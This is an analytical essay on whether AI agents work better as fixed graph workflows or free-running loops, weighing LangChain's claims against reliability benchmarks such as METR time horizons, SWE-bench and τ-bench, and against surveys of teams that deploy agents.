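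For a documentation agent, Runkle and Chase kept the graph. The agent takes a request sent in the chat program Slack and turns it into a proposed change to the documentation, ready for a person to review. It divides the work as follows:

- Ordinary code handles the operations in Slack and in Linear, which tracks tasks.
- Single model calls, with no tools, classify the request and synthesize the results.
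- Full agents work on the reference pages and the conceptual guides, each in its own loop.

Every documentation request arrives through the same channel and ends as the same kind of proposal, so a model has no useful choice to make about those steps. But nobody can know which files an agent will need to read until it starts on a request. In research, nearly the whole job is unpredictable in this way.

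Runkle and Chase wrote that early graph nodes held ordinary code or one model call, but a node can now hold a whole agent because agents have become reliable enough to trust with real work. LangGraph can also start an agent for each piece of a task during a run, so a developer can require that research come before synthesis without knowing how many sources there will be. Runkle and Chase said that combining graphs and agents in this way makes agents cheaper, faster and more predictable, but they gave no measurements, and their post ends by inviting readers to try LangGraph.

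In November 2026, Chase told *The Wall Street Journal* that an agent's behavior is hard to control. As Dina reported it, he was explaining what LangChain's products are for and didn't say that developers should set the path in advance, so the remark doesn't show that he had returned to his 2024 position. Developers can control an agent with a graph, but they can also use better instructions, narrower tools, human approval or a check around a single tool, and LangChain offers software for all of these.

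## What the evidence says on the points in dispute

Over the years Chase has blamed agents' failures on weak planning, missing constraints and poor context. The problem a developer should fix first depends partly on whether an agent that fails a task would have succeeded on another try.

### Inconsistency or inability?

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent try. Its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* tries, which researchers call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Its chance of succeeding every time, which they call pass^k, is *p*ᵏ. If *p* is 0.9 and *k* is 8, pass@k is nearly 1, but pass^k is only about 0.43. Pass@k measures capability, or what a system can do on at least some tries, and pass^k measures reliability.

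An average score doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same requests every time or fails at random. Two refund agents could each get half of all requests right, one by always succeeding on the same half and the other by having an even chance on every request. If a tester repeats each request eight times, the first agent gets half of the requests right all eight times, while the second does so on only about one in 256. The first agent lacks something, perhaps a tool, some information or a better model. The second can already do the work, so code that removes a choice or catches a bad result might be enough.

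Chase's case for structure gets stronger if most real failures are like the erratic agent's. Even then, fixing the path only helps with inconsistency about which step comes next. An agent that sometimes misreads a receipt will still sometimes misread it when code decides when to read it. If most failures are like the steady agent's, developers need better models, tools or context.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for inconsistency on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and all five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, so they were able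 to answer the questions but didn't always do so.

That drop is less surprising than it sounds, since a 97% success rate on each try gives only about an 89% chance of succeeding on all four independent tries. Each original question was also included only if at least one of five models answered it wrong at least once in four tries, so the 86% is not an estimate of how models do on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

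Kelly and colleagues tested single questions, not agents, because they wanted the results to reflect the model and not the software around it. An agent makes many calls to a model, and errors can add up. If each of 20 steps has a 97% chance of going right and the agent never corrects a mistake, it will finish the job 54% of the time. But a model in a loop can often catch and fix a mistake. Correcting mistakes seems to matter a lot in practice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that models were completing increasingly long software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes this mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

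Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents using 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on every task from two benchmarks, with 165 research and file-handling tasks from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They also reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it consistently, and overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost nonexistent on GAIA.

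This is partly because they deliberately defined reliability separately from accuracy. To measure consistency of outcome, they took the agent's success rate *p* on each task, calculated (2*p* − 1)² and averaged the results. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. An agent that improves from 20% to 80% on every task scores 0.36 both before and after, although its chance of succeeding five times in a row has risen from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 3. Their study is good evidence that agents are inconsistent, but it doesn't show that the chance of repeated success has barely improved.

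Rabanser and colleagues also found that, across repeated runs, agents chose similar kinds of action but varied the order much more. A developer who fixes the order with a graph would remove that variation. It is less clear whether this would prevent many failures, since an agent can search two databases in either order and get the same answer. They couldn't test this because they used only one harness for each benchmark.

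The τ-bench tasks, which are similar to the refund example, included rules about identity checks, unauthorized changes, correct amounts and customers trying to get around policy. The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones. For every model, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Code that calculates the refund might prevent some of these mistakes.

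METR instead measures the length of task an agent can complete. It times skilled people on software tasks, runs each agent six times on each task, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

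An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, whether it always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the others or gets mixed results on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. For that model at least, inability and inconsistency were both common near its horizon.

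Businesses usually need success rates much higher than 50%. When METR released its figures for GPT-5, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that the model's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. A curve of METR's type through GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons reaches 99% only for tasks that take a person about half a minute. If a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours had a curve of the same shape, it would reach 99% at about six minutes.

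Those last two figures are rough. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The curve also assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. The rate of improvement is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

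Real work also seems to be harder than METR's tasks. OpenAI's staff gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and OpenAI estimated that the agents completed 46% of them without help in October 2026. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that time horizons at 80% success extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some failures still seem to come from a lack of ability. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

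Chase was therefore right that agents are often unreliable at jobs they can do. But better models are reducing this problem as well as extending what agents can do, since a model that can complete longer tasks also succeeds more often on short ones. The figures are a reason for developers to check an agent's work and put essential rules in code, but a much weaker reason to set every step in advance.

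### Do fixed paths beat the loop?

A controlled test would compare two versions of an agent, one in which code chooses the next step and one in which the model does. Both would use the same model, tools, instructions, documents and budget. The tester would run every task several times on each version and record successes, broken rules and costs. If the code-directed version succeeded every time on more tasks, Chase's 2024 advice would look right. If the model-directed version did as well or better, developers would need some other reason to fix the steps in code.

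AlphaCodium, which Chase cited in 2024 as an example of useful engineering, wasn't tested this way. Its developers reported in January 2024 that GPT-4, given five attempts at each programming-contest problem, solved 19% with a single well-written prompt and 44% with their fixed sequence of steps. But AlphaCodium also wrote and ran tests and used 15 to 20 model calls for each solution, and the single prompt did none of this, so the comparison doesn't show that the fixed order caused the gain.

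Agentless, released in July 2024, challenged the loop more directly. Developers at the University of Illinois built it to fix reported bugs in three set stages. It finds the code that probably needs changing, writes several possible fixes, and runs tests to choose one. It solved 32% of the 300 problems in a benchmark called SWE-bench Lite, more than any open-source agent at the time, including much more elaborate systems that let the model explore. It cost about 70 cents per problem.

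The advantage didn't last. That autumn Anthropic put an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple loop with a command line and a file editor, and it solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had checked. Agentless scored about the same with that model, 50.8%. In January 2025 OpenAI reported that o3-mini, a reasoning model, solved 39% of the problems with Agentless and 61% with OpenAI's own tools for editing and debugging code over many rounds. By that summer, SWE-bench's developers were getting about 65% from Claude Sonnet 4 with mini-SWE-agent, a loop of roughly 100 lines of code whose only tool was the command line.

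The 65% came from a newer model, so it can't be credited to the loop. The o3-mini comparison is more informative because the model stayed the same, but OpenAI's system had different tools as well as a freer path. Still, this history fits Brown's prediction well, because the fixed path was ahead when models were weak, level when a better model was used, and well behind when the model was trained to reason.

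One would also expect the loop to do best at coding, because AI companies train their models heavily on it and an agent can run tests to find its mistakes. A claims department has no test suite for checking whether an agent has interpreted a policy correctly. These benchmarks also measure only how often an agent solves a problem, so a loop could get the best score on all of them and still sometimes skip a required step, such as an identity check.

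LangChain ran a test in February 2026 that is sometimes taken as evidence for structure. Trivedy (2026), in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*, kept the model fixed at GPT-5.2-Codex and changed only the harness of LangChain's coding agent. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents do through a command line, rose from 52.8% to 66.5%. That's about 12 more tasks. LangChain made several changes:

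- The instructions told the model to plan, build, test and fix, in that order.
- When the model tried to finish, code stopped it and reminded it to check its work against the task.
- Code gave the model a map of the directories and a list of available tools at the start.
- The model received warnings when time was running out, or when it had edited the same file many times.
- The harness assigned more reasoning to planning and checking than to the work in between.

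The model still chose its own actions throughout. The forced reminder came closest to a fixed step, but the model decided how to check its work. Most of the other changes gave it better instructions or information, such as the directory map, which is an example of what Chase called pushing context. The result therefore supports his later emphasis on context more than his earlier emphasis on paths.

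The test can't show which changes mattered most, because LangChain made them together. The reasoning setting alone had a large effect. With the highest setting throughout, the agent kept running out of time and scored 53.9%, hardly better than its starting score. The next setting down scored 63.6%. LangChain found the agent's mistakes by studying its runs on the same benchmark used for the final score. Trivedy warned that changes could fit particular tasks too closely, but reported no score on a separate set of tasks. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to other work.

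Other results do suggest that the harness matters. The same model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 can vary by more than 20 percentage points between harnesses, according to *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* (2026). But removing structure can also improve a harness. *Harness Engineering*, a blog post about LangChain's test, cites Manus, whose developers rewrote their agent five times in six months and got their biggest gains by removing structure. LangChain had a similar experience when it moved its research agents from a graph to a loop, though neither company's account includes a controlled comparison.

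For coding, the evidence favors a loop with good tools, tests and context. But none of these comparisons isolates the effect of letting the model, rather than code, choose the path, and none covers the routine business processes where Chase most often recommends structure. For those processes, the main argument for a fixed step is still the certainty it gives, which doesn't depend on a benchmark.

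### What do teams deploy?

If fixed paths were useless, few companies would be likely to use them for real work. Chase's worries about reliability would look exaggerated, or at least outdated, if companies had mostly moved to free-running loops.

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). They based their main survey results on the 86 systems that were in production or in a pilot. Sixteen of the 20 teams used predefined workflows. Only one let its agent explore without constraints, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automated checks. Of the 60 survey respondents who answered a question about how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said ten or fewer, and 47% said fewer than five.

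One team's agent helps clinicians get insurance approval. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks, but it works out for itself how to do each step. This is close to the mixed design Chase recommended in 2025.

The teams said they chose to give up some capability to keep control of their agents. Reliability was the main reason. When Pan and colleagues asked about priorities, 38% of respondents put core technical performance first, a category that includes reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more users. Compliance came first for 17% and governance for 3%. Many teams also restricted what an agent could do without fixing the steps it took. Some agents could read a company's systems but not change them, and others could only suggest actions for an engineer to carry out.

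This shows that Chase understood what builders wanted, but not that their designs worked best. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark for their own agent and relied on user feedback, live comparisons and expert review, so most had no systematic way to find out whether a loop would have done better. Some choices also had more to do with maintenance than performance. One team kept using old models because newer ones could break the prompts and workflows it had built around the old ones, the kind of problem Brown warned about.

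The sample also has limits. Pan and colleagues found their first teams through their own professional contacts, and most of the 20 teams were in the Americas. The teams used models such as Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Many programmers did not notice long-running agents starting to work until that winter, after the study had ended, so some of these teams may since have loosened the constraints on their agents.

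LangChain's own surveys are larger but provide less information about design. Its *State of Agent Engineering*, published around the start of 2026, surveyed more than 1,300 engineers, managers and executives. It found that 57% had agents in production and 32% named quality as a top barrier. In the company's 2024 survey of about as many people, 51% had agents in production. LangChain sells software for finding and fixing quality problems, and people who answer its surveys are probably more likely than most to be building agents. "Quality" could also cover problems ranging from wrong answers to an unsuitable tone, so the 32% doesn't measure how many agents behave inconsistently.

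The spread of agent frameworks isn't good evidence for fixed paths either. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* reports that adoption of frameworks such as LangChain and LangGraph has doubled, based on data from customers of its monitoring software. But a team that uses LangGraph may still be running a loop. Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had written their own agent software, often because a basic loop was easy to write and a framework was hard to fit to their existing systems.
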